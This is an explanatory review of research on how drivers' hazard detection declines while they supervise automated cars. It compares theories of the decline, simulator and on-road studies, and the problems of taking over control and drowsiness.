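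A weaker brain response can also mean that the main task is taking up more attention, but the drivers' own ratings make underload the more likely explanation. The response also weakened within minutes, too soon for a long watch to have exhausted anyone. But this effect concerns how much attention drivers give an automated car from the start, so it doesn't explain why they would detect fewer hazards after 30 minutes than after five. The brain response and the drivers' self-rated alertness also fell over the whole session, which Solís-Marcos and colleagues attributed to mental fatigue.

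The overload and underload explanations overlap. *Underload on the Road* argues that partly automated driving causes underload, yet it defines passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by a task that demands little. The overload account also relies on depleted resources, but attributes the depletion to high demand.

### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about the effects of changing the task. Researchers have said more about harder tasks and side tasks than about rest, so the last column is partly inference.

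| Account | The task gets harder | The driver gets a side task | The driver rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Steeper decline | Steeper decline, especially if both tasks use the same resources | Recovery, and more of it after a longer rest |
| Low arousal | Shallower decline, if the extra demand is stimulating | Shallower decline | Recovery if the break is stimulating, but little from sitting quietly |
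| Mindlessness | Shallower decline, if the driver can no longer respond by routine | Shallower decline, because the side task breaks the routine | Recovery, even after a short interruption |
| Mind wandering | Shallower decline, because less attention is free to wander | Shallower decline, if the driver's attention then returns to the road | Recovery until attention drifts again |

The speed of recovery distinguishes the accounts better than recovery itself, since all of them predict some recovery after rest. Mackworth's observers improved sharply after a short telephone message telling them to try harder, which hardly gave exhausted mental resources time to refill. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that rewards improve performance during a vigil, but only briefly.

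The overload account can explain a short recovery after a message or a reward with an extra assumption. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that brain cells hold a reserve of stored sugar, which a person draws on only when the task seems worth it. A message or a reward could then improve detection briefly even though the normal supply is low. The reserve might exist, but adding it makes the account harder to refute, because both a quick recovery and the lack of one would then be consistent with it.

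Adding a side task has made the decline in detection worse in some experiments and removed it in others. Mishler and Chen describe experiments by Helton and Russell in which people watched for a letter O among Ds and reversed Ds. Performance declined more steeply when they also had to hold words or locations in memory, as the overload account predicts. In a simulated air traffic control task, the decline disappeared when people had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. According to Mishler and Chen, the harmful side tasks tend to be continuous, load memory and overlap with the watching, while the helpful ones tend to be brief and occasional. Both accounts could therefore be right, but for different kinds of side task.

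### The 2019 test of demand

The follow-up study at Texas Tech aimed to determine which explanation holds for drivers. The researchers reasoned that if drivers were underloaded, those with more cars to check, or less predictable ones, should do better. Instead, those drivers detected fewer hazards. This counts against a simple underload account, in which boredom is what mainly limits performance.

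Poorer detection in harder drives is weak evidence that overload causes the decline, because a harder task usually produces more errors whether or not mental resources are running out. People make more mistakes reading small print than large print, even on the first line. If overload causes the decline, the gap in detection between hard and easy drives should widen with time. It did in the 2019 data, but not by a statistically significant amount.

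One point in favor of the overload account is that averaging over ten-minute periods could make a steeper early decline in detection look like a lower level throughout. If attention drains quickly, much of the extra loss may occur within the first few minutes.

A bigger limitation is that the study didn't test drivers who had little to do. Even the slower drives presented a car every four seconds. Many researchers think performance follows an upside-down U and is best at a moderate level of demand. If so, all four Texas Tech groups may have been on the overloaded side of the curve, where more demand worsens performance, while a driver on an empty highway may be on the other side. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though a later study did not replicate this. Researchers can also use the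 curve to explain opposite results unless they say beforehand where a task lies on it.

The researchers also cited the high ratings of workload and stress, along with the loss of sensitivity, as evidence of overload. But people working hard to stay attentive to something dull could give the same ratings, and the loss of sensitivity is in doubt.

### A monotonous highway

*Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (Körber, Cingel and colleagues, 2015) tested a drive that came much closer to giving people nothing to do. Twenty people supervised a partly automated car for 42.5 minutes on a simulated six-lane highway. The researchers measured reaction times with a separate task, tracked the drivers' eyes and asked about mind wandering.

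Mind wandering increased during the drive. Blink frequency, blink duration and pupil size also changed significantly, which the researchers took as signs of passive fatigue. But reaction times did not change significantly, so despite its title, the study did not find a vigilance decrement in the usual sense of slower or fewer responses. Later papers, including those by Mishler and Chen and by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, nevertheless cite it as evidence of one.

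The study found no slowing in reactions, but with 20 people it could have missed a modest one. The reaction task may also have kept the drivers more alert than they would have been without it. The task was probably to respond to tones, since Solís-Marcos and colleagues cite the study as a precedent for their own. A daydreaming driver will hear a tone but may not notice a ladder in the lane, so steady reactions to sounds are weak evidence of how drivers would react to hazards on the road. Körber and colleagues left the effect on reactions to critical events for later research.

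The increase in mind wandering is still good evidence that attention drifts during a quiet automated drive, but it doesn't show that automation caused the drift. *Underload on the Road* states that drivers in this study reported more mind wandering than after manual driving, although its table lists only automated driving for the study. A long manual drive on the same highway might have had a similar effect.

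### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen ran the most direct test of the two accounts in automated driving. They recruited 117 licensed drivers, about 20 years old on average, and told them they would be helping to train an automated vehicle. Each participant watched the 45-minute video on a 27-inch monitor and had to press the space bar whenever an oncoming car crossed the center line, which 68 of the 1,350 cars did. The system honked at each press. Before starting, participants practiced for two minutes and had to catch at least four of five hazards without help.

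The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group only watched the road. Another heard eight recorded, very easy general knowledge questions at random points in the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The third group heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles an hour, and had to look at the scene to answer. Both question groups answered "yes" or "no" aloud, and no question coincided with a hazard.

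Mishler and Chen expected both sets of questions to help if drivers were underloaded, and the driving questions to help more because they were more engaging. If drivers were overloaded, the researchers expected both sets to do harm, and the driving questions to do more harm because they used the same visual resources as the search for hazards.

For the analysis, the researchers divided the 68 hazards into four consecutive sets of 17. The table gives the averages across all participants. A′ measures sensitivity, and higher values of B″D indicate a more conservative response bias.

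| Part of the drive | Hit rate | Response time | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 1,028 ms | 0.991 | −0.05 |
| Second | 96.6% | 1,051 ms | 0.981 | 0.02 |
| Third | 93.4% | 1,115 ms | 0.973 | 0.07 |
| Fourth | 93.8% | 1,114 ms | 0.978 | 0.11 |

The decline is small in absolute terms, at less than one extra miss per 17 hazards. But the share of hazards that people missed rose almost fivefold, from 1.3 to 6.2 percent, although the hazards were easy to see. False alarms were rare and did not change significantly.

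The general-knowledge questions improved hazard detection. Over the whole drive, the group that received them caught 98.0 percent of the 68 hazards, missing between one and two per person. The other two groups each caught 94.5 percent, missing nearly four per person. The hit rate also declined less with the questions. It fell only between the first and second parts of the drive, whereas in the other groups it kept falling into the third. This difference in the decline was statistically significant, unlike the one in the 2019 Texas Tech study.

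The questions did not stop people's responses from slowing. Response times rose by about 86 milliseconds during the drive, with no significant difference between the groups. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels seven to eight feet in that time.

The questions also did not clearly change how people felt, as the differences between the groups were not significant. On average, distress rose by 0.44 standard deviations of the starting scores, engagement fell by 0.73, and worry barely changed. The separate tests for each group list 44 degrees of freedom, which would normally mean 45 people per group, or 135 in all, rather than 117. This may be only a reporting error, but it is a reason to trust the stress results less than the hit rates.

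### Does the result favor underload?

Neither overload nor underload alone explains the whole pattern. If drivers were overloaded, the general-knowledge questions should have hurt performance, and if they were underloaded, the driving questions should have helped. Mishler and Chen concluded that both processes were involved. In their view, all the questions re-engaged drivers, but the driving questions also competed for visual attention, which canceled out the benefit.

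This explanation is possible, but the experiment did not measure the benefit and the harm separately, so some balance of the two could explain any effect of the driving questions. The driving questions also differed from the others in two ways, since they were about the road and required people to look for something. Asking whether a driver must stop at a red light would separate these differences, because the question is about driving but can be answered without looking for anything.

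The test of overload was also weaker than it appears, because eight easy questions in 45 minutes, or one every five or six minutes, add little to the demands of checking 1,350 cars. The questions may even have served as short rests, which should help if overload causes the decline. Mishler and Chen themselves compare them to a brief break. The result counts against the claim that any added task makes monitoring worse, but it doesn't show that a demanding one would be harmless.

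Mishler and Chen found further support for their mixed explanation in the signal detection measures. They treated the loss of sensitivity as a sign of depleted resources and the shift in bias as a sign of disengagement. By that reasoning, the general-knowledge questions mainly counteracted disengagement, because they significantly reduced the shift in bias over time but not the loss of sensitivity. However, the group that answered questions had slightly higher sensitivity on average (0.987 against 0.978), so the effect wasn't clearly limited to bias.

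The reasoning is also open to question because a driver can become more conservative just by learning that hazards are rare. Mishler and Chen's practice session, like the one at Texas Tech, had about twice the main drive's share of hazards. Mishler and Chen reply that practice was the same for everyone, so it cannot explain why bias shifted less in one group. That reply is sound for the difference between groups, but practice could still account for part of the shift that all the groups shared.

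The fall in engagement isn't clear evidence of underload either. In a dispute over earlier research, Fraulini and colleagues warned against treating a lower engagement score as proof that people had chosen to withdraw their attention, since an exhausted person could also score low.

### Resource control: a combined account

Mishler and Chen drew on a 2015 theory by David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek that combines the two accounts. As Hemmerich and colleagues summarize it, a person's attention is limited, but the amount stays constant rather than running out. The mind wanders by default, so keeping attention on a task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking toward a goal. This control weakens as the task goes on, and a growing share of attention goes to unrelated thoughts.

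Suppose a driver always has 100 units of attention. At the start of a drive, 90 are on the road and 10 are on other things, but after half an hour the split is 60 to 40. The driver will still notice a truck swerving into the lane if that takes 40 units, but will now often misjudge whether a distant car is over the line if that takes 80. Performance on the harder task has declined because less attention is on the road, even though the total is unchanged.

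The theory explains several findings that are hard to explain with the older accounts. A message or a question can restore performance quickly because the attention was still available and only needed redirecting. Performance can decline more on harder tasks even if boredom is what first makes attention drift. The theory also fits Körber and colleagues' results, because drivers whose minds wandered more could still have had enough attention left to react to a simple signal.

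However, the theory can explain known results more easily than it can predict new ones. Predicting whether detection will decline requires knowing how much attention the task needs and how fast control weakens, and the theory quantifies neither. If Körber and colleagues' drivers had slowed down, the theory could have explained that just as well by assuming that the reaction task needed more attention. It also doesn't predict Mishler and Chen's result by itself, because both kinds of question should have interrupted stray thoughts. Explaining why the driving questions failed requires the separate assumption about competition for visual resources.

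One testable claim of the theory is that executive control weakens during a vigil. Hemmerich and colleagues report mixed evidence: one study found no such decline, while another found a weak tendency for people whose control declined more to lose more vigilance. According to the theory, control weakens because people adopt less effortful strategies once they learn how rarely signals appear. Hemmerich and colleagues describe this explanation as rather abstract and the theory as not extensively tested.

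Another test would be to interrupt drivers at random and ask what they were just thinking about. If resource control is right, detection should stay fairly steady during the moments when drivers report that their minds were on the road, and decline overall because those moments become rarer. If resources run out, detection should decline even while drivers are concentrating. Mishler and Chen could not make this comparison because, as they acknowledge, their stress questionnaire covers much more than unrelated thoughts.

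According to a related theory, the opportunity-cost model, this drift occurs because people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing a task against the value of whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. As a dull task goes on, the alternatives seem more worthwhile. Students watching a screen for course credit have little reason to keep trying. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study that found no decline in sensitivity among mammogram readers, for whom a miss could mean an undetected cancer. But high stakes evidently don't always prevent a decline, since the airmen who searched for submarines missed more of them as their flights went on.

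### Less sensitive, more reluctant or not watching

Much of the case for overload depends on whether observers really lose sensitivity. On this account, an observer whose resources run down will find it harder to distinguish critical signals from harmless events, even while still trying. Boredom would more likely make people respond less often or briefly stop watching.

McCarley and Yamani's response curves in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* gave evidence of a true loss of sensitivity, alongside a shift in bias and more lapses. Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the loss of sensitivity:

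- Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes. They found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a more conservative bias. The evidence for a loss of sensitivity was only "anecdotal", a statistical label for very weak support.
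- *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalyzed data from 553 people on a different task and attributed the decline to bias and lapses.
- *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* used pairs of small marks at varying distances and found changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.
- Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reported a shift in bias without a loss of sensitivity.

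These results weaken the argument that the loss of sensitivity measured in the Texas Tech studies and by Mishler and Chen shows overload. Both teams used A′, which cannot separate a lapse from a real difficulty in seeing the hazard. But the results don't establish underload either. Mind wandering would produce lapses, but some overload theorists also expect lapses when resources run low. And a more conservative bias may come from learning how often hazards occur, without any change in attention.

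All of these were laboratory tasks. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used response curves to separate bias, sensitivity and lapses in drivers watching for road hazards. The closest attempt is a student pilot study, *Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle* (Brooks, 2024). Nine people drove a realistic simulator, either by hand or with partial automation, for four five-minute stretches while listening to tones of varying pitch and pressing a button for any above 500 hertz. Those who drove by hand were less accurate and more conservative, perhaps because steering left them less attention for the tones. Neither group's performance declined over time, but a study with nine people and 20 minutes of driving could easily miss a decline. Drivers could also hear the tones without looking at the road, so the task did not test how well they watched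 it.

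## Automated against manual driving, in simulators and on real roads

Everyone in the 2018 and 2019 Texas Tech studies supervised an automated car. They missed more hazards as time went on, but a driver who is steering might also become less attentive over 40 minutes on a straight, foggy road. To find out whether automation causes the decline, researchers need people to look for the same hazards for the same length of time, with and without automation.

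Automation might make drivers less attentive from the first few minutes, or it might make their attention decline faster. Only a faster decline would mean that automation worsens the vigilance decrement itself.

### The same hazards, with and without automation

The Texas Tech team compared automated with manual driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024; first published online in 2022). For 40 minutes, 26 drivers either supervised the automation or drove by hand, and both groups pressed a button when they saw a dangerously stopped car. As noted earlier, the two groups' workload ratings barely differed.

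According to *Mind the road*, the hit rate fell over time in both groups. Drivers in the automated group also made more false alarms over time and became less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones. Neither of these measures changed reliably in the manual group. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) instead write that manual driving performance in the same experiment did not change over time. The first account is probably more accurate because it treats hits separately from the other measures. It also fits the paper's title, since "more severe" implies some decline without automation.

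If the manual group's hit rate fell while its false-alarm rate held steady, its sensitivity can't have stayed exactly the same. For example, if a driver's hit rate drops from 80 to 70 percent with false alarms fixed at 5 percent, A′ falls from 0.93 to 0.90 and d′ from about 2.5 to 2.2. A loss of that size could easily go undetected with only about 13 drivers in each group (assuming equal groups). The manual drivers may have had a milder version of the same problem.

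In the 2022 result, hits fell while false alarms rose. A real loss of sensitivity would produce this pattern, and so would guessing by drivers who had stopped checking carefully, but a more conservative bias or looking away part of the time would not. The 2022 result is therefore better evidence of a true loss of sensitivity than the 2019 result, in which hits and false alarms both fell.

False alarms among supervising drivers held steady in 2018, fell in 2019 and rose in 2022, although the three tasks were very similar, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of these results. Only the decline in hits appeared each time, and it appeared in the manual group too.

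### An hour of driving at night

*Mind the road* describes a longer comparison, in which 28 people each spent an hour supervising automated driving and an hour steering manually on a simulated road at night. The order varied between people, and they had a break of about four minutes between the two drives. White cars appeared beside the road every four to six seconds, and drivers pressed a button for the 12 to 15 percent that stuck out into the lane.

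The researchers recorded brain activity from the scalp. Alpha waves, which tend to strengthen when people disengage from what they are looking at, were stronger with automation than without it, and they strengthened over the hour in both conditions. In the recordings from a standard electrode cap, alpha power was about 55 percent higher with automation, a larger difference than the increase of about 36 percent over an hour of driving.

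However, alpha power did not rise significantly faster with automation. Similarly, a measure of how far the drivers' eyelids had closed was two to three times as high with automation in nearly every ten-minute period, including the first. Eyelid closure may account for some of the difference in brain activity, since closing the eyes strongly increases alpha waves.

These measurements suggest that automation made people less alert from the start, and that their alertness then declined over time whether or not they were steering. Solís-Marcos and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their shorter simulator drives.

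Not every measure was worse under automation. Variation between heartbeats, which tends to increase with drowsiness, rose significantly only when people drove by hand. Their steering also got worse, with the typical distance from the center of the lane growing from 53 to 62 centimeters over the hour. Supervising drivers cannot show this decline because the car does the steering. The comparison therefore depends on the measure, since eyelid measurements alone would show automation to be worse throughout.

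Hazard detection hardly differed between the conditions. Drivers judged about 99 percent of the cars correctly in both, but this figure overstates how well they detected hazards, because someone who never pressed the button would have been right about at least 85 percent of the cars. If all the errors were misses, drivers would have missed about 9 percent of the dangerous cars.

Response times changed differently over the drive in the two conditions, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). Supervising drivers responded faster than manual drivers for the first 20 minutes, then slowed to about the same response times. The two groups did not differ significantly in any single ten-minute period. On this evidence, automation gave drivers a small early advantage that disappeared, but did not make them slower to respond than manual driving did.

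The manual drive was also unusual. The simulator controlled the speed, and a gust of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds, sometimes by more than a meter. In Saxby and colleagues' experiment, drivers who had to correct for gusts stayed more engaged than those who drove normally. Comparing automation with a windy drive may therefore exaggerate how alert people stay when driving manually on a calm highway.

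A separate comparison, *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, gave people a five-minute test of their reactions to simple signals after each drive. Of the participants, 72 percent were slower after supervising than after driving by hand. In drives without music, the average difference was 16 milliseconds in one study and 22 milliseconds in another. Only the second was significant, and the analysis behind the first included just nine people. The difference is too small to matter much in braking, about two feet at 60 miles an hour, but it is further evidence that supervising leaves people less alert.

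### Four cars on the interstate

The best on-road evidence for a faster decline comes from *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2023). Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, with and without their Level 2 systems. The researchers recorded response times to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance got worse over time, and more so with automation. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attributed the differences between cars to the design of the cars' displays and controls.

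This appears to be the same experiment that Strayer, Cooper and colleagues had reported in *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), with the same four car models and some of the same researchers. There, 71 people aged 21 to 64 drove on two interstates near Salt Lake City, one straight and busy, the other winding and quiet. Some drove only one of the cars and 24 drove all four, on different days. Each drive lasted about 20 minutes and was followed by a ten-minute break. If the data are the same, the total of up to 160 minutes mentioned earlier was split across separate drives.

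During each drive, people did the detection response task described earlier, pressing a switch when a small motor taped to one arm vibrated. Strayer and colleagues found that with automation, people responded slightly more slowly and missed more vibrations. Their alpha waves were also slightly weaker, the opposite of the result in the night-driving simulator. Driving mode accounted for at most 2.7 percent of the variation in any measure, and the researchers concluded that arousal and workload did not differ meaningfully between automated and manual driving.

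Two overlapping teams, probably using the same drives, drew rather different conclusions. One team emphasized how small the average difference was and interpreted slower responses as a sign that drivers paid more attention to the road. The other emphasized that responses slowed more quickly with automation and interpreted this as a decline in vigilance. Both can be right about their own measure, because a small average difference can hide a change over time.

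The two interpretations of a slow response are harder to reconcile. The change over time supports Biondi and colleagues' interpretation, because drivers are unlikely to have watched the road more and more closely as the drive went on.

### What a vibration can stand in for

Responding to a vibration is also quite different from noticing a ladder. The vibrations came about 15 times a minute, so they were neither rare nor hard to anticipate. Every one required a response, so there were no harmless events to reject. The task barely counts as a vigilance task under the definition that goes back to Mackworth.

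The driver also feels the vibration wherever they are looking. Someone reading a text message can press the switch promptly and still run into the ladder. Another driver might press late because their full attention is on a truck that has begun to merge, and the late response would count against them even though they were watching the road properly.

Still, probes let researchers measure changes in drivers' responses on a real highway without putting anyone in danger. They give hundreds of responses in a 20-minute drive, enough for a precise measure, whereas the automation might not fail at all in that time. Responses to real failures would measure hazard detection directly, which probes do not, but there would be so few that the measure would be very imprecise.

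### Remembering the billboards

A driver who misses hazards may be attending to something else. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi studied where drivers' attention goes by putting billboards beside a simulated highway. Twenty-seven people drove for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with automation, passing ten billboards in each drive. Each billboard showed a well-known logo. Afterwards, the participants took a surprise test with the 20 logos they had passed and 15 that had not appeared.

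| Average per ten-minute drive | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Billboards looked at | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Total time looking at billboards | 3.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Billboards recognized afterwards | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Recognized, out of those looked at | 51% | 70% |

People with automation looked at more billboards and remembered more of what they had looked at. They spent 42 percent of the time looking at the road and mirrors, compared with 65 percent when driving by hand. The extra three seconds on billboards explain only a little of that difference, so they must have been looking at other things too.

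Jalal Eddine and colleagues concluded that drivers were taking in their surroundings rather than staring blankly. This counts against the idea that supervising simply makes people drowsy, at least in the first ten minutes, because a driver who remembers a coffee logo was awake and attentive, though to the wrong thing. The finding also fits the resource control account, in which attention remains available but is directed elsewhere.

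The eye-tracking results need some caution because, on average, drivers recognized slightly more billboards than the tracker recorded them looking at. Judging by the averages, they recognized roughly four in ten of the billboards with no recorded glance, but wrongly recognized only 9 percent of the logos that had not appeared. Either they saw many logos in their peripheral vision, or the tracker missed short glances.

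Changes during the drive were less clear. With automation, drivers looked at an average of 2.7 of the first three billboards but only 2.1 of the last three, and remembered those they looked at equally well. When driving manually, they looked at a similar number throughout but remembered fewer toward the end. If the figures for automated driving are right, drivers looked at only about one of the four billboards in the middle, which is strangely few. Looking at fewer billboards is not necessarily a loss of vigilance, since a supervising driver does not need to look at them.

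### Six weeks of commuting

Most participants in these experiments were new to automation, and novelty may have kept them alert. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety charity. They recruited 30 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation and lent each a car for six to eight weeks of commuting. Before and after those weeks, the drivers travelled the same two Utah interstates, with and without automation, while responding to vibrations. The table gives their average response times in milliseconds.

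| Interstate and mode | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, by hand | 431 | 419 |
| Straight road, automated | 476 | 439 |
| Winding road, by hand | 435 | 434 |
| Winding road, automated | 483 | 479 |

At first, automation slowed responses by 45 milliseconds on the straight road and 48 on the winding one. After practice, the difference shrank to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but was still 45 on the winding one. Strayer and colleagues inferred that practiced drivers paid less attention to an easy road when the car was steering. But the drivers may also have learned to supervise more efficiently. Brain activity did not help to decide between these explanations, because neither alpha waves nor the theta waves used to measure workload differed between automated and manual driving or changed with practice.

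This experiment compared whole drives several weeks apart, not the beginning and end of a drive, so it did not test the vigilance decrement. Practice might leave average attention unchanged and still make it decline faster within an hour, or the reverse.

Cameras recorded the participants during their commutes. They used automation more than 70 percent of the time, mostly when driving was easy, and received more warnings from the car as they gained experience. With experience, they also did more unrelated things, such as using a phone, in both automated and manual driving. Automation did not make them visibly more tired or fidgety, but in surveys they said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander.

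*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a journal article on the camera recordings, argues that whether automation causes fatigue depends on the question "compared to what?", which applies to all these comparisons. It gives the example of online videos that show people asleep while their car drives itself. Viewers blame the automation, but the same people might have fallen asleep while driving manually and left the road, in which case automation prevented a crash.

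### Why some studies find no decline

Other experiments have found little or no decline even in long, dull tasks. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Vigilance On The Move* (Szalma, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), detection stayed stable as people moved through a realistic scene. Participants still found the task stressful, and the researchers concluded that whether detection declines depends on how the task is set up. Brooks found no decline in either automated or manual driving, but that pilot study, a student project at Old Dominion University, was too small and short to show much.

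The experiments that compared automated with manual driving over time differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Length of each drive | What drivers responded to | Change with automation | Change by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenlee and colleagues | 40 minutes | Dangerously stopped cars | Fewer hits, more false alarms | Fewer hits |
| *Mind the road* | 60 minutes | Cars sticking into the lane | Slower after a fast start | Steady |
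| Biondi and colleagues | Probably about 20 minutes | Vibrations | More slowing | Less slowing |
| Brooks | 5 minutes, four times | High tones | None found | None found |

The difficulty of seeing the hazard probably matters more than the length of the drive, since the longest drive produced no clear loss of accuracy. In the night drive, a parked car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds and grew larger as the driver approached. In the 2018 Texas Tech study, according to *Mind the road*, a parked car was visible for only 200 milliseconds. A driver whose attention lapsed for one second would still catch the car in the night drive but miss the one in the Texas Tech study. If so, lapses would slow responses to hazards that are easy to see and cause misses when hazards disappear quickly.

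That explanation is incomplete, because misses became more common in Mishler and Chen's experiment even though people had five seconds to respond. However, their participants only had to press a key and did not sit in a simulator with a steering wheel. Their sample of 117 was also large enough to detect a drop of a few percentage points, which would be hard to detect with 28 people, let alone nine.

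### From foggy simulators to real highways

Much of the simulator evidence comes from students, and the drivers in the Texas Tech comparison were about 19 years old on average. Both groups were equally young, so age can't explain the difference between them, but it could affect the size of that difference. Steering takes more conscious effort from a new driver than from someone with 20 years of experience. The experienced driver may find driving by hand on a quiet highway nearly as dull as supervising automation, so the advantage of manual driving might be smaller among older drivers.

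The fog in the Texas Tech simulator also limits the comparison with real roads, because few people driving by hand would keep to 60 miles an hour when they could see only 175 feet ahead. Most would slow down to give themselves more time to respond. The decline found in the simulator is therefore most relevant to hazards that appear suddenly, and less so to a ladder that a driver could see from a quarter of a mile away.

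Frequent hazards in the simulator may have made automated driving compare too favorably with manual driving. The simulator presented hundreds or thousands of times as many hazards as a real test car encounters, so drivers supervising the automation regularly had something to do. On an empty highway they would have almost nothing to do, while drivers without automation would still have to steer. The difference in alertness between the two groups could therefore be larger there than in the simulator, even if drivers miss far fewer hazards in total.

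Road studies avoid these problems but have the opposite bias. In the Utah experiments, a researcher sat beside the driver, the drives were short, and a mistake could have killed someone. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, another road study of partly automated driving, participants disagreed that automation made traveling boring, rating the statement 2.3 out of 5. Cabrall and colleagues had already found that simulator and road experiments differed greatly in the instructions and conditions they gave drivers. So when a simulator study finds a decline and a road study doesn't, the setting is only one of several possible reasons.

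Ownership may also matter. Strayer and colleagues' 2020 paper describes research by Dunn and colleagues, mostly on cars that could either steer or control their speed but not both. Drivers who borrowed such a car for a month remained attentive when using its automation, whereas owners were more likely to do other things. Participants in most road experiments resemble the borrowers rather than the owners, who will supervise these cars for years.

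A more realistic test would put experienced owners on the road alone for an hour or more, with no vibrating motor, and count the hazards they missed. But real hazards are too rare for a study of a few dozen drivers, and staging them in traffic would be dangerous. Researchers will probably continue to rely mainly on simulators to study missed hazards and on road studies to learn how drivers behave when a mistake has consequences.

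## What the decline means for taking over control and for passengers

A driver who notices a hazard on a real road must also take over from the automation and avoid it, which most of the simulator experiments did not require. Pipkorn (2022) warns in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that researchers who record a single response time can miss problems later in this process. The table divides a takeover into five steps, based loosely on Pipkorn's scheme, and applies them to the ladder in the road.

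| Step | Level 2, with no warning | Level 3, after a request to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See the ladder | Hear or see the request |
| Understand | Realize that the car will not avoid it | Look up and find out what is wrong |
| Decide | Choose whether to brake, steer or do both | The same |
| Move | Get hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake | Put down a phone or book, then do the same |
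| Act | Brake or steer, then settle back into steady driving | The same |

Lost vigilance is most harmful at the first step, noticing the hazard, because a driver who notices late has less time for all the other steps. Suppose a car is going 60 miles an hour when the ladder comes into view 300 feet ahead. The driver needs 1.2 seconds to understand, decide and move, and hard braking then takes about 170 feet. A driver who notices the ladder immediately will stop about 25 feet short of it, while one who notices a second later will reach it at about 37 miles an hour.

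The decision to take over may also suffer. Drivers in several of the experiments became more reluctant to respond as time went on. On a real road, a driver who has watched the car brake correctly for an hour might see a ladder ahead in time to brake but wait for the car to do it.

### With and without a warning

Pipkorn tested drivers in real cars on a test track and on public roads. A hidden human driver simulated the automation, a method called Wizard of Oz. In Pipkorn's example of a hazard, the car ahead suddenly changes lanes, revealing a garbage bag on the road.

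Some participants supervised an "assisted" car, roughly Level 2, which drove very reliably until it failed to avoid an obstacle. A notable number crashed into it. Others used an "automated" car that prompted them to take over before the same event, and none of them crashed. Pipkorn places the second system closer to Level 4 because it would stop safely by itself if the driver did not respond. But its driver, like a Level 3 driver, was still expected to take over when prompted.

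With the request, people didn't have to notice for themselves that they needed to take over, and they were already driving by hand when the obstacle appeared, so they faced it much as any driver would. The two results come from separate experiments, and other differences between them may also have contributed. Still, there were a notable number of crashes without the request and none with it, which suggests that a reliable early warning matters a great deal.

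Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they are fully back in control. On public roads, Pipkorn's participants spent less time looking at the road ahead than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness of the situation. A car at 60 miles an hour covers more than 600 feet in that time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to settle after a takeover, and drivers' heart rates took longer.

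### Drowsy drivers and takeover requests

Level 3 drivers don't have to watch the road, so the danger is that they will be drowsy when the car signals them to take over. This is a different problem from the vigilance decline measured at Texas Tech.

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, studied 60 people aged 18 to 87 on a simulated three-lane highway. Half drove by hand, and half used Level 3 automation with nothing else to do. Within each half, some had slept normally, while others had slept about five hours and came to the simulator at night. Trained raters judged their sleepiness from signs such as yawning and long blinks.

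Automation made even well-rested people sleepy. After 35 minutes their average rating was 3.3, which Vogelpohl and colleagues describe as intermediate fatigue. Well-rested people who drove by hand never averaged more than 1.5. Half of the short sleepers who used automation reached intermediate fatigue within 25 minutes. Several people in the automated groups closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

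The well-rested group had to take over after about an hour, while the short sleepers had to take over as soon as they looked moderately sleepy. The well-rested drivers took 2.4 seconds on average to switch off the automation, and the short sleepers took 3.2 seconds. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 70 feet in the extra 0.8 seconds. Vogelpohl and colleagues call the difference marginal, and with about 15 drivers in each group it could easily be due to chance. Both groups were also drowsy by then, so the comparison doesn't measure how much slower a drowsy driver is than an alert one.

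A clearer difference came later in the takeover. People who had used automation first glanced at the speedometer after 12.2 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds for those who had been driving by hand. This may mean they took longer to understand the situation. But a driver busy watching the road may also have good reason to check the speedometer later.

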